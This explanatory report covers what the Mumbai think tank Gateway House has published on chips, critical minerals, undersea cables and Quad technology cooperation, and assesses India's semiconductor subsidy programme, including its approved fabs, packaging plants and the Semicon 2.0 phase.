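# Gateway House on semiconductors, critical technologies and Quad supply chains

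## What is Gateway House, and what has it published on chips and critical technologies?

Gateway House, also called the Indian Council on Global Relations, is a Mumbai think tank that works on India's foreign policy. Manjeet Kripalani, a business journalist, and Neelam Deo, a career diplomat, founded it in 2009. Since 2020 it has argued that the Quad, a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, should add economic and technological cooperation to its security ties. Much of that argument concerns critical and emerging technologies, the official label for technologies governments treat as strategic, such as chips, AI, quantum computing, 6G and biotechnology.

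Kripalani ran Businessweek magazine's India bureau from 1996 to 2009, and Gateway House traces its origin to a fellowship she held in 2006–07 at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. Deo had been India's ambassador to Denmark and Ivory Coast, then consul general in New York. According to EducationWorld, an Indian magazine that profiled Kripalani in 2026, the first funding came from the Mahindra Group and three business leaders, Mohandas Pai, Venu Srinivasan and Rakesh Jhunjhunwala, and work began in a donor's parking lot. Most of India's foreign-policy institutes are in Delhi, near the ministries, while Gateway House is near the companies. Kripalani told EducationWorld that it is the only foreign-policy think tank in India outside Delhi, but Bengaluru has at least one other.

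In a press release, Gateway House (2021) called itself "independent, non-partisan and membership-based" and said its purpose was to engage India's leading corporations and individuals in debate and scholarship on foreign policy. It also hosts Track 1.5 dialogues, which are informal meetings between officials and outside experts.

In November 2026 the Gateway House staff page listed eight people. Only one, Karthik Narayan Venkataraman, a research assistant to Kripalani, was listed under research. Apart from the founders, the others run publishing, the library, branding, education projects and the office. EducationWorld gives a higher count of 12 scholars and fellows, presumably because most fellows do not appear on the staff page, and credits them with over 100 research papers and more than 2,200 articles since the founding. With so few researchers on staff, the range of subjects depends heavily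 on who the fellows and outside contributors are.

### The Quad

The Quad has no treaty or secretariat. It grew out of joint relief work after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, met as a diplomatic forum in 2007, lapsed, and revived in 2017. The four leaders began meeting in 2021. Beijing has called it an "Asian NATO". Rajiv Bhatia, a former ambassador and a distinguished fellow at Gateway House, rejected that label in a 2021 podcast, arguing that the four countries cooperate on international law and security in the Indo-Pacific without forming an alliance. The podcast is on Gateway House's website alongside its *A time for concerted action among Quad countries*.

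Leaders' meetings later became hard to arrange. In May 2026, two days after the foreign ministers met in New Delhi, Gateway House published *The Quad, reset*, which welcomed renewed American engagement but expressed concern that a leaders' summit was "still not visible", although India had held the chair since 2024. The leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, on the sidelines of a Southeast Asian summit. According to Hindustan Times' *Quad in Manila* (2026), they expanded cooperation on maritime security, critical supply chains, cybersecurity and emerging technologies.

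### The stages of the chip supply chain

Chips are the hardest of these supply chains to rearrange, because a handful of firms in a handful of countries control each stage.

Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers lay out a circuit using specialised software. American companies lead in both the software and the designs. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, for example, design chips but own no factories. India's strength in design is its engineers. *Complement to Succeed*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, argues for Indian cooperation with Taiwan and points to India's large body of engineers, many of whom have handled the entire design cycle. They work mostly for foreign firms, which own the designs and keep the profits.

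Equipment and materials are a second bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. American and Japanese firms make most of the other machines, and Japanese firms are strong in wafers and specialised chemicals. *India’s Semiconductor Push*, from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, points out that China set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in its Made in China 2025 plan and still relies on foreign equipment.

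A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. India's government press office, PIB, says Taiwan makes more than 60% of the world's semiconductors and nearly 90% of the most advanced. The first figure is plausible only for contract manufacturing, in which a fab makes chips to other companies' designs, because Samsung, Intel and others make large volumes of their own. South Korea leads in memory chips through Samsung and SK Hynix, according to IDSA. Anulekha Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in Delhi, writes that China has quickly gained market share in older kinds of chip at the expense of Taiwan and South Korea.

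In the last stage, assembly and packaging, firms cut the finished wafer into chips, then enclose, connect and test them. Taiwanese firms lead here too, with over half of the world's contract revenue in 2018. This stage needs far less capital than a fab, and newcomers usually start with it.

A fab in India would not necessarily make chips that an AI company could use. That depends on the process node, which The Secretariat's *India Is Building Its Semiconductor Future. Here's How* defines as the size of the features that a fab can etch onto a chip, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Smaller features leave room for more transistors, the switches that do the computing, and so tend to make a chip faster and more efficient. On recent processes the number is closer to a trade name than a measurement, but a smaller number still indicates a more advanced process. When The Secretariat made its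 comparison, Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was already producing 3 nm chips, while India's proposed fabs were in the 28 to 65 nm range.

Mature-node chips, those of roughly 28 nm and above, go into cars, appliances, power systems and defence equipment, where reliability matters more than speed. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 graphics processor (GPU) that many laboratories used to train AI models, needed TSMC's 7 nm process, and its successors use finer ones. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory right beside it, and demanding packaging to join the two. India could therefore succeed completely with mature-node chips and still import all its AI compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models.

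### What Gateway House has published

Gateway House's largest work in this area is an institutional report, *Quad Economy & Technology Task Force* (2021). A group of 31 members from the four Quad countries and the European Union deliberated for five months, chaired by Lisa Curtis of the Center for a New American Security in Washington and Surjit Bhalla, then India's executive director at the International Monetary Fund. Gateway House had announced the project as the first Quad task force on economics and technology. Before the report came out, the chairs presented its argument publicly at an interim meeting that Gateway House hosted in June 2021 and in a television interview that it reposted that August. Princeton University's library catalogue lists Christopher Conte as the report's creator and Gateway House as its publisher, which suggests that a professional writer drafted it for the group.

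The recommendations Gateway House announced cover vaccines, critical minerals, financial technology, undersea cables and 6G standards, but not chips. In July 2025 Gateway House drew on the report again in an article on critical minerals, bylined "Gateway House Staff", and offered the same remedy as four years earlier.

Most of the remaining work is by individuals, whose views are not the institution's position. Gateway House's *Manjeet Kripalani* page lists a 2021 series on digital manufacturing that profiled a glass plant in Gujarat, a centre in Pune that helps small firms digitise, and a company that uses AI to study factory workers' movements. In a later piece on the Gateway House site, Kripalani urged the G20 countries to build an open-source "AI Stack" for public benefit. Sameer Patil, a former fellow whose work Gateway House still hosts, covered cybersecurity and defence. Gateway House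 also publishes outside contributors. Its *Sanjay Anandaram* page lists an article and a podcast by Anandaram, a co-founder of iSPIRT, an Indian software-industry think tank.

AI has become a larger part of Gateway House's work since 2023. In August of that year, Gateway House published a call for a national AI strategy. In 2026 it published *India’s quest for sovereign AI*, which refers to AI that a country can build or control for itself. It then published an article on the electricity that AI needs and one on public data.

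These are the publications closest to technology supply chains, in order of date:

| Date | Title | Form and contributor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Aug 2020 | *India’s geopolitical time has come* | Article by Kripalani for CIGI, a Canadian think tank | India as a supply-chain partner |
| 11 Mar 2021 | *Digital Manufacturing in India* | Article by Kripalani | Factory technology |
| 5 Aug 2021 | *Quad collaboration on economics and technology* | Television interview with Curtis and Bhalla | Technology, supply chains, cables |
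| 23 Aug 2021 | *Quad Economy and Technology Task Force Report* | Institutional report | Five areas of Quad cooperation |
| 19 May 2022 | *Digital public goods for the Indo-Pacific* | Article by Anandaram | India's public digital platforms |
| 30 Jun 2022 | *Indian cyber resilience in the Indo-Pacific* | Work by Patil | Cybersecurity |
| 27 Oct 2022 | *Space and Undersea Cables* | Web publication | Communications infrastructure |
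| 1 Jun 2023 | *Resilience and Inclusivity in Cross-Border Digital Supply Chains* | Policy brief for the G20's think-tank forum | Trade in digital services |
| 10 Aug 2023 | *Firing India-U.S. partnership on all engines* | Kripalani's interview with Atul Keshap | US-India technology ties, the Quad |
| 24 Aug 2023 | *India’s AI Future* | Article | National AI strategy |
| 4 Apr 2024 | *China, Quad and emerging technologies* | Article | Competition with China |
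| 7 Nov 2024 | *Strategic autonomy through technology innovation* | Podcast with Anandaram | India as a technology provider |
| 3 Jul 2025 | *Diversifying supply chains for critical minerals* | Institutional article | Rare earths |
| 7 May 2026 | *India’s quest for sovereign AI* | Article by the Distinguished Fellow for Law and Education | Technological self-reliance |
| 28 May 2026 | *The Quad, reset* | Article | State of the Quad |
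| 9 Jul 2026 | *The missing pillar of India’s sovereign AI* | Article | Energy for AI |
| 19 Aug 2026 | *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* | Article | Public digital systems as a basis for AI |

### Where the coverage is thick and where it is thin

Gateway House's coverage is most extensive on the Quad and on topics related to chips, namely minerals, cables, standards and digital public platforms. It has very little on chips themselves. Searches of the site by author and subject found no article devoted to semiconductors, Taiwan's place in the industry, export controls on chips (rules that require a government licence to send listed technology abroad), or Pax Silica, the US-led coalition for chip and AI supply chains. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, according to Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Many of the site's listings would not open, so articles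 on these subjects may exist.

Gateway House's closest piece to an article on chips is its July 2026 article on energy. Gateway House lists chips and compute first among the existing priorities of India's AI strategy, then discusses electricity, which it describes as neglected.

iCET, the US-India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology that the two national security councils lead, appears in the title or summary of just one item found, the August 2023 interview. Kripalani asked the questions; the answers came from Keshap, who heads the U.S.-India Business Council, a body that speaks for companies with a stake in closer ties. It is useful testimony about what those companies wanted, and weak evidence of what Gateway House itself thinks. The later US-India pieces that Gateway House lists, from June 2025 to January 2026, deal with a trade agreement, tariffs, visa fees and high-school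 exchanges.

Ten consecutive items from May 2026 in Gateway House's listings give a fair idea of its usual mix of subjects. Four are about Africa, one is about the Quad and one is about AI. The other four are an interview with Bangladesh's former prime minister, a Myanmar memoir, a podcast on state elections and a book on Asia's balance of power.

Other institutions have done the detailed work on chips. The American and Indian chip-industry associations commissioned *Assessing India's Readiness to Assume a Greater Role* (2024) from ITIF, a Washington think tank, which based it on two trips to India and dozens of interviews. ORF has published Nandi's paper on the lessons of China's chip strategy and another by Prateek Tripathi on the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) assessed the India Semiconductor Mission, the government agency that vets and subsidises chip projects, four years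 after its launch. NITI Aayog, the government's own policy institute, set out ten years of priorities in *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026).

Staffing probably explains part of the gap. Patil, the fellow whose work was closest to technology and security, has left and now directs ORF's centre for security, strategy and technology, according to RUSI's *Dr Sameer Patil*. Kripalani told EducationWorld that future research would focus on Asia and the Southeast Asian countries. That plan includes East Asia, so research on Taiwan and South Korea may yet cover chips.

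## What does Gateway House want the Quad to do about technology supply chains?

Gateway House gives its fullest answer in the August 2021 report of its Quad Economy and Technology Task Force. The idea for the task force dates from 2019. Gateway House spent six months talking to executives, technology experts, investors and diplomats from the four countries, and in May 2020 its staff picked five areas for cooperation. The task force first met on 23 March 2021, eleven days after the Quad's leaders held their first summit.

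According to the summary by Gateway House (2021), each area, from pharmaceuticals to undersea cables, had its own working group. Gateway House also acted as secretariat. It announced a six-month study in April 2021, and the group finished a month early.

The staff, not the members, chose the subjects. They did so in the first months of the pandemic, which probably explains why the list includes medicines but not chips. The chip shortage that stopped car plants around the world began only at the end of 2020.

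### Minerals

The task force's most specific advice was to develop deep financial markets for rare earths and other critical minerals, like those for bullion and oil. Rare earths and gallium are now sold through private contracts, long-term purchase agreements and thin spot markets, according to *The Quad should share intel on critical-mineral supply risks*, an article in The Strategist, on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website. Outsiders rarely see the price. A bank considering a loan for a new mine has little idea what the ore will sell for in ten years, and the mine's owner cannot insure against a fall in price.

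An oil producer can sell part of next year's output now, at a fixed price, on a futures exchange, so its lender can count on the income. An airline that buys the oil futures fixes its fuel costs. With enough traders, no single buyer or seller moves the price much.

But this depth depends on having many independent producers, and China refines the vast majority of the world's rare earths. Until other countries refine at scale, a futures price would mostly follow Chinese output, and Chinese producers could still flood the market to bankrupt a competitor. Rare earths are also seventeen elements, sold at many purities, and the volumes of some are too small to sustain active trading on an exchange. Futures would help a new mine survive ordinary price swings, but would not by themselves create a second source of supply.

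The task force also proposed a mechanism to monitor takeovers of mineral assets, especially by state-owned companies, which it blamed for monopolies and artificial shortages. Each Quad government already screens foreign purchases at home. A shared mechanism would presumably let them exchange information, so that a buyer Australia rejects could not acquire similar assets elsewhere unnoticed. But many deposits are in countries such as Congo and Indonesia, where no Quad government can block a sale. Monitoring could warn of a takeover there, but someone would still have to make a better offer to prevent it.

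Minerals are the area where the Quad has come closest to what the task force proposed. The foreign ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative in Washington in July 2025, though DW reported that they shared few details. The details followed on 26 May 2026. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026) refers to up to $20 billion of government and private support for mining, processing and recycling. The four countries "intend to mobilize" this sum "through new and existing efforts", so an unknown part of it is not new. *The Quad must coordinate across three areas*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats carrying out the pledge as work still to be done.

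Two clauses of the framework resemble the 2021 proposals. The four governments aim to develop or strengthen their powers to review mineral transactions that threaten national security, which goes further than monitoring. They will also consider whether "high standards marketplaces" and price mechanisms are feasible. Such a marketplace would be fairly close to the task force's idea, but would presumably admit only minerals produced to agreed standards.

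A price mechanism, such as a guaranteed minimum, keeps a mine open when the price collapses, because a government or a buyer pays the difference. That would deal with flooding of the market, which a futures market does not. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, notes that members of FORGE, another US-led minerals forum, still have to define how price mechanisms would be set up and upheld.

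The resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced the framework, which came nearly five years later. In between, China restricted exports of gallium and then of several rare earths, which gave all four governments a much stronger reason to act.

### Cables and standards

Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. The task force wanted a public-private partnership to create an independent cable provider in the Indo-Pacific. Private companies build and own most cables, and they lay them where the customers are. A provider with public funding could also serve small islands and lease capacity to any carrier on equal terms. The summary does not specify who would own it or what it would cost.

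The task force saw cables as a field in which the Quad's companies lead. This is partly true, but one of the three leading companies, Alcatel Submarine Networks, is from France, which is outside the Quad. In 2021 Alcatel, SubCom of the United States and NEC of Japan together held 87 per cent of the market for making and laying cables. China's HMN Technologies held another 11 per cent.

Security is the other motive. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that Chinese law gives the state the right to tap cables wholesale, and that nobody can challenge this in court, whereas the American tapping that Edward Snowden exposed was illegal. This distinction may reassure governments choosing a supplier less than it reassures RSIS.

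The Quad has had a looser cable partnership since 2023. It supports technical advice, training and separate national projects, and has no common provider. At the Manila summit in November 2026, the leaders welcomed an expansion of Australia's contribution to cover electricity cables, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026). Pacific Forum's *Policy recommendations for Quad cooperation on submarine cable protection in the Indo-Pacific* suggests a smaller step that would suit an informal group. The four countries could lease some cable repair ships together, since only about 60 are in service.

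The task force's last large proposal was about technical standards, the specifications that let one company's phone work on another's network. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can collect royalties from its rivals and gets a head start in selling equipment. The task force wanted the Quad to coordinate its participation in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, and to add a sub-group on standards to its technology working group. It also wanted a 6G strategy, either through the Quad or through the D-10, a proposed group of ten democracies. One weakness of the proposal is that company engineers write most mobile specifications in an industry body called 3GPP, where governments can pay for more of their engineers to attend but cannot vote proposals through.

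In September 2021, a month after the report, a Quad fact sheet announced contact groups on standards for advanced communications and AI, much like the proposed sub-group. The report is unlikely to have prompted them, because standards were already on the leaders' agenda at their first summit, before the task force had met.

The four Quad countries are divided on 6G. In February 2024 the United States, Japan, Australia and seven other governments endorsed joint principles for 6G, but India did not. The Manila press release does not mention 6G.

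### The case for a Quad chip partnership

A month after the task force began work, Pranay Kotasthane (2021) of the Takshashila Institution argued in *Siliconpolitik* that the Quad should start with chips, which the task force had left out, and leave harder questions, such as data protection, for later. He called chips "metacritical" because progress in AI, 5G and electric vehicles depends on them.

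He did not think any country could make itself self-sufficient. Intel manufactured most of the chips it designed and still relied on 16,000 suppliers. TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on a plant in Arizona that would make 5 nm chips from 2024, by which time 5 nm would no longer be the newest process. Kotasthane therefore set a more modest goal: enough spare capacity that no adversary can dominate the supply chain, and enough skill at every stage to stay ahead of China and, if relations worsen, to constrain it. The four countries have different things to contribute, as his figures show:

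| Country | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 62% of the 2018 revenue of firms that design chips but own no fabs; most design software | Low-cost manufacturing and packaging |
| Japan | Nearly 70% of etching gas; two firms with 57% of silicon wafers | Design firms (1% of 2018 revenue) |
| Australia | Silica, gallium and indium; mining and materials research | Any large chip company; risk capital |
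| India | Engineers; design centres of eight of the largest chip companies | Its own chip designs; large commercial fabs |

His example of Arm, the British firm whose processor designs are used in most mobile phones, is out of date. He counted Arm as American because Nvidia had agreed to buy it, but that deal collapsed in February 2022 and Arm stayed with its Japanese owner, SoftBank.

Kotasthane's main proposal was a consortium that would pool money to build fabs across the four countries, including some for mature-node chips, and give the Quad's design firms preferential access. He saw the cost of design software as one reason Indian firms sell engineering services and own few products, so he proposed a joint fund to reduce it. The four countries would also work together on RISC-V, a free alternative to the processor architectures that Intel and Arm control. Their governments would ease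 visa rules for chip engineers and align their export controls.

He acknowledged that the Quad lacked leading-edge manufacturing and that Taiwan and South Korea would have to join at some point. But he wanted the four members to begin without them, because he thought only the four had a clear enough motive to outpace China. Choosing where to put the fabs is harder. His plan has no rule for deciding which country gets one or who covers its losses, and governments that spend taxpayers' money usually want the factory at home. The United States, Japan and India have each since subsidised plants on their own soil.

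On 24 September 2021, Quad leaders announced an initiative to map chip capacity, identify vulnerabilities and strengthen supply. In *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, Kotasthane welcomed it as a move away from national self-sufficiency, and also asked for a jointly held fund and for the United States to relax its limits on technology transfer.

Sadler reported in *Quad countries finish mapping critical minerals vulnerabilities* that the working group had finished its map by the Tokyo summit of May 2022. At the summit, the leaders also issued a statement of principles on critical technology supply chains, and in September 2024 they announced a contingency network for chip supply. Sharing information helps governments learn earlier which parts will run out in a shortage, but it adds no capacity, and the four countries have not pooled money for a fab.

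Lisa Curtis, who had co-chaired the task force, later took a position close to Kotasthane's. Curtis (2024), in *The Quad’s role in shifting to resilient technology supply chains and energy security*, wrote that the members' technology industries differ widely and that each country should focus on what it does best. She thought new supply chains would last only if like-minded countries built them together, even while the United States acted alone to restrict China's access to technology.

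### Is the Quad ahead of China?

Gateway House returned to the Quad's technology in April 2024 from a military angle. In *China, Quad and emerging technologies*, Lieutenant General S.L. Narasimhan, its adjunct distinguished fellow for national security and China studies, argued that the four countries still have an edge in space, cybersecurity, AI and quantum computing but that China is catching up fast. He compared the Quad's 3,124 operational satellites with China's 493. China's launches had risen from 39 in 2018 to 67 in 2023, and he expected 100 in 2024, but China made 68 that year.

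The satellite comparison is weak evidence. Narasimhan gives no breakdown by country, but the total must be overwhelmingly American, since India, Japan and Australia had at most about a hundred satellites each. The total was also out of date, because SpaceX alone was operating more than 5,000 Starlink satellites when the article appeared, well above his figure for the whole Quad. Newer numbers would make the lead look larger, but most of it would come from one company's internet service. A simple count also counts a small broadband satellite the same as a radar satellite that can track ships at night.

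His other figures, on cyber and AI, have the same problem, since only the United States is ahead of China on either measure. The cyber ratings, which he attributes to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, give the United States 5 out of 5, China 4.5, Australia 4, India 3 and Japan 2.5. The 2023 AI ranking he uses puts the United States first, China second, Japan 12th, India 14th and Australia 15th.

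The sum of national totals is therefore a poor measure of what the four countries can do together. India's navy gains nothing from an American satellite unless Washington shares the data. Evidence of joint capability would be satellites the four direct together, raw data they share routinely, or systems they own jointly. The programmes Narasimhan lists are much more limited, and include exchanges of satellite data on climate and disasters and a cyber-awareness campaign with 85,341 participants.

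Narasimhan writes that giving other countries satellite pictures for their weather forecasts is "simply not enough", and he urges the four Quad countries to collaborate seriously on AI, quantum technology and defences against drone swarms. This part of the article is stronger, and it does not rely on the totals. If three of the four countries trail China individually, they have good reason to want American technology. It is less obvious what the United States would get in return, and Narasimhan does not address this.

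### A narrower agenda, and Pax Silica

Pooling of that kind would need the leaders' approval, and they did not meet for more than two years after September 2024. Their foreign ministers kept meeting, and IANS's *Quad advances shared priorities, expands regional engagement in 2026* (2026) lists three ministerial meetings that year, in New Delhi, Manila and Atlanta. Still, an analyst quoted in Khan's *Quad Takes Security Seriously With Maritime Exercise* (2026) thought that without a summit in 2026, many would have concluded that the Quad was "dying a second death".

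The United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026) describes a meeting of 35 officials, academics and industry figures in Sydney that February. They largely agreed that the Quad should focus on fewer priorities, including critical minerals, subsea cables and space security.

Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026) describes the Manila summit as centred on security. The leaders' text contains no chip initiative, but it announces a forum for business leaders in early 2027. The task force had wanted companies to play an integral part in the Quad's discussions. The text also backs an accelerator to fund access to AI across the region. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan.

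By then the United States was working on chips through a different group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with Japan and Australia among the first signatories. India joined in February 2026. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands followed in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which says the coalition covers AI technology, chips, critical raw materials and energy. Members hope to depend less on China for all of these.

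The Dutch signature matters because of ASML, but Martindale (2026) notes in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* that tension continues over restrictions in the American MATCH Act. TechNews reported in *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) that Taiwan attended the June summit without signing the coalition's declaration.

In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). India had joined Pax Silica nine months earlier, though some Indian headlines presented the declaration as its entry.

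Pax Silica looks much like the wider group that Kotasthane hoped the Quad would grow into. South Korea, Singapore, Israel and the EU are members, and Taiwan at least participates. But the United States set it up separately from the Quad, and India joined after the founding members. Pax Silica adds supplies that the Quad lacks, above all Dutch equipment and South Korean memory chips. India has a weaker position in it, as one of more than a dozen members, than in the Quad, where it is one of four and has held the chair.

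Minerals remain on the Quad's agenda, but they are also on the agendas of Pax Silica and FORGE. The United States belongs to all three, so the Quad's $20 billion could easily include money its members have already promised elsewhere.

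## What does Gateway House say about India's chip ambitions, and how have the incentives worked?

Gateway House appears to have taken no position on whether India should subsidise chipmaking. The closest it comes is a podcast, *Unfolding Geopolitics, Episode 15* (2024), in which Kripalani talks to Sanjay Anandaram of iSPIRT, the software-industry think tank. In its written introduction, Gateway House starts from the premise that India must turn from a consumer of technology into a global provider to become a developed economy by 2047, which fits its later articles on sovereign AI. The introduction does not mention chips, however, and India could become a provider through software and payment systems without making chips. The views in the episode on institutions, innovation policy and strategic autonomy are Anandaram's as a guest.

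The other items Gateway House lists under innovation policy for 2022 to 2024 cover subjects such as AI in farming, electric vehicle finance and work visas for foreign students. Its one article from that period on learning from Taiwan is about disinformation. The evidence on whether India is becoming a chip provider therefore comes from the government's programme, which is now five years old.

### How the subsidy works

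In December 2021 the cabinet approved ₹76,000 crore (about $10 billion; a crore is ten million) for chips and displays and created the India Semiconductor Mission. A company applies, the Mission appraises the plan and the cabinet approves it. The company and the Mission then sign a fiscal support agreement, which sets the terms for payment. This last step is slow: going by the Mission's dates, the agreement came about six months after approval for 3D Glass, a packaging firm, a year after for Tata's fab and fourteen months after for ASIP, another packaging firm.

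The original terms reserved the top rate of 50 per cent for fabs at 28 nm or finer. In 2022 the government offered 50 per cent of project cost for fabs at every process node and for packaging plants, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in "Programme for Development of Semiconductors"*. The government pays "pari passu", or alongside the company's own spending, so the company gets the money while it is building and the government shares the loss if the plant never sells a chip.

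States add their own money. Gujarat committed a further 20 per cent for Tata's fab, as Business Standard reported.

Tata Electronics is building its fab with Taiwan's PSMC at Dholera, in Gujarat, at a headline cost of ₹91,000 crore. If all of that were eligible for subsidy, the central government would pay half, ₹45,500 crore, which is 60 per cent of the 2021 package. Gujarat would pay ₹18,200 crore and the companies the remaining ₹27,300 crore.

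The real figure is probably lower. In March 2025 the central government committed to paying half of the *eligible* costs, according to Business Standard, and the eligible sum does not appear to be public. The approved projects together cost over ₹164,000 crore. Half of that is ₹82,000 crore, more than the entire package, which also has to pay for chip design. Eligible costs must therefore be lower than headline costs, unless the government plans to overspend. *India's Semiconductor Industry Leaps Forward*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, put the subsidy for Dholera and two packaging plants at $4.8 billion out of $15.2 billion, or 32 per cent. The same share of Dholera alone would be about ₹29,000 crore. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment still found it unclear how much of the package companies had taken up.

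Chip design has a separate and much smaller scheme. It refunds up to half of a firm's design costs, capped at ₹15 crore, provides expensive design software, and later pays the firm a few per cent of its sales. In 2021 the cabinet aimed to support 100 Indian companies and help at least 20 of them reach a turnover above ₹1,500 crore (about $160 million) within five years, according to narendramodi.in's *Cabinet approves programme for development of semiconductors*.

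By August 2026 the government had approved 24 design projects for funding and 105 smaller firms for software, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026). Universities and other institutions had sent 211 designs for manufacture. Fabs had produced seven chips, some at 12 nm, which no fab in India can make. These are signs of activity, but the Bureau gives no figures for turnover, which was the target.

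### What the money has produced

The first round of applications produced no fab. Taiwan's Foxconn left a $19.5 billion venture with the Indian mining group Vedanta in July 2023, and a smaller plan that relied on Israel's Tower Semiconductor stalled. The government had reopened applications in June 2023 and has since approved twelve projects in six states, beginning with a packaging plant for the American memory maker Micron. The dates below come mostly from India Semiconductor Mission announcements.

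| Project | State | Type | Approved | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Gujarat | Memory packaging | Jun 2023 | In production, Feb 2026 |
| Tata-PSMC | Gujarat | Silicon fab | Feb 2024 | Under construction |
| Tata | Assam | Packaging | Feb 2024 | Under construction |
| CG Semi | Gujarat | Packaging | Feb 2024 | In production, Jul 2026 |
| Kaynes | Gujarat | Packaging | Sep 2024 | In production, Mar 2026 |
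| HCL-Foxconn | Uttar Pradesh | Packaging | May 2025 | Groundbreaking, Feb 2026 |
| 3D Glass | Odisha | Advanced packaging | Aug 2025 | Groundbreaking, Apr 2026 |
| SiCSem | Odisha | Silicon carbide fab | Aug 2025 | Support agreement, May 2026 |
| ASIP | Andhra Pradesh | Packaging | Aug 2025 | Support agreement, Oct 2026 |
| CDIL | Punjab | Power devices | Aug 2025 | Approved |
| Crystal Matrix | Gujarat | Gallium nitride displays | May 2026 | Approved |
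| Suchi Semicon | Gujarat | Packaging | May 2026 | Approved |

Eight of the twelve plants are for assembly and packaging, including all three confirmed in production. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, expected two more plants to open by the end of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Five semiconductor plants to be operational by end of 2026, says Vaishnaw*. The Mission had announced no further openings by 6 November, though the two plants may have opened.

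Vaishnaw's early production dates were optimistic. At Dholera's groundbreaking in March 2024, he promised a chip from Micron by December 2024 and one from Dholera in December 2026, according to The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). Micron began commercial production fourteen months late. CG Semi's plant took 27 months from groundbreaking to production.

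Dholera will miss its target by about a year and a half. Vaishnaw now expects commercial production in mid-2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the fab was still under construction, though in "advanced stages", according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). Tata's leadership described it as on track to meet its commitments, which must mean the revised ones. The original date was probably never realistic, because it allowed 33 months from groundbreaking, only six more than CG Semi took to build a much simpler packaging plant.

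The fab will also start with older technology than Tata had advertised. In Tata Sons' annual report for the year to March 2025, the chairman called 28 nm the starting point of the group's chip business. But TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says production is expected to rely mainly on 90 nm. Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. PSMC rightly called this the usual order, and a new workforce learns more safely on a forgiving process, but Tata's reply is hard to reconcile with the annual report. Because the 2022 terms pay the same rate for every node, Tata loses no central subsidy by starting with older ones.

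### Semicon 2.0

The cabinet approved the second phase, Semicon 2.0, in July 2026 with a budget of ₹127,500 crore (about $13 billion). The India Semiconductor Mission lists six pillars: chip design, machines and materials, more fabs, packaging, research and development, and talent. Applications are open for machines and materials, fabs, and packaging. The Mission will release the money over six years.

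The new rates are lower. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre notifies Semicon 2.0 with Rs 1.27 lakh crore outlay*, silicon fabs get 40 per cent, while compound-chip fabs, display fabs and advanced packaging get 35 per cent. Conventional packaging gets 25 per cent, half its earlier rate. The lower rate for conventional packaging seems sensible, since India has already attracted companies in that area. The new money is only for future investments, so Dholera stays on its old terms, according to ifeng's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026).

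The government expects the scheme to bring in about ₹400,000 crore of investment, according to PIB's slides. Vaishnaw told reporters that India could reach nearly 10 per cent of the world chip market in the coming years (News On AIR, 2026). India is still very far from that share, with three packaging plants confirmed in production and no commercial silicon fab.

### Is it money well spent?

The usual argument for the subsidy is security of supply. India's electronics output grew from about $21 billion in 2014–15 to $127 billion in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *The semiconductor industry in India*, and most of the chips in these products are imported. A long interruption in supply would affect telephone networks, power grids and weapons as well as consumer goods. NITI Aayog also presents lower import dependence as a matter of strategic autonomy.

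A working fab would help with this. *Semiconductor Clusters in the Making*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Dholera's planned output at 50,000 wafers a month, enough to matter to Indian carmakers even if it is only a few per cent of TSMC's capacity. Packaging plants offer much less protection, because a plant in Gujarat has nothing to package if wafers stop arriving from Taiwan or Singapore.

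Critics point out that a fab also runs on imports. PSMC supplies Dholera's process, ASML will supply machines, and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan will supply light-sensitive coatings and acids. Vaishnaw says making a chip takes about 250 chemicals and 50 gases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Semicon 2.0*. The government's response is the machines-and-materials pillar, and Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹700 crore in a materials plant at Dholera. I think a better response would be that these dependencies differ in urgency. An installed machine keeps working for years with spare parts, and a fab can stockpile many chemicals, but a country without a fab runs out of chips.

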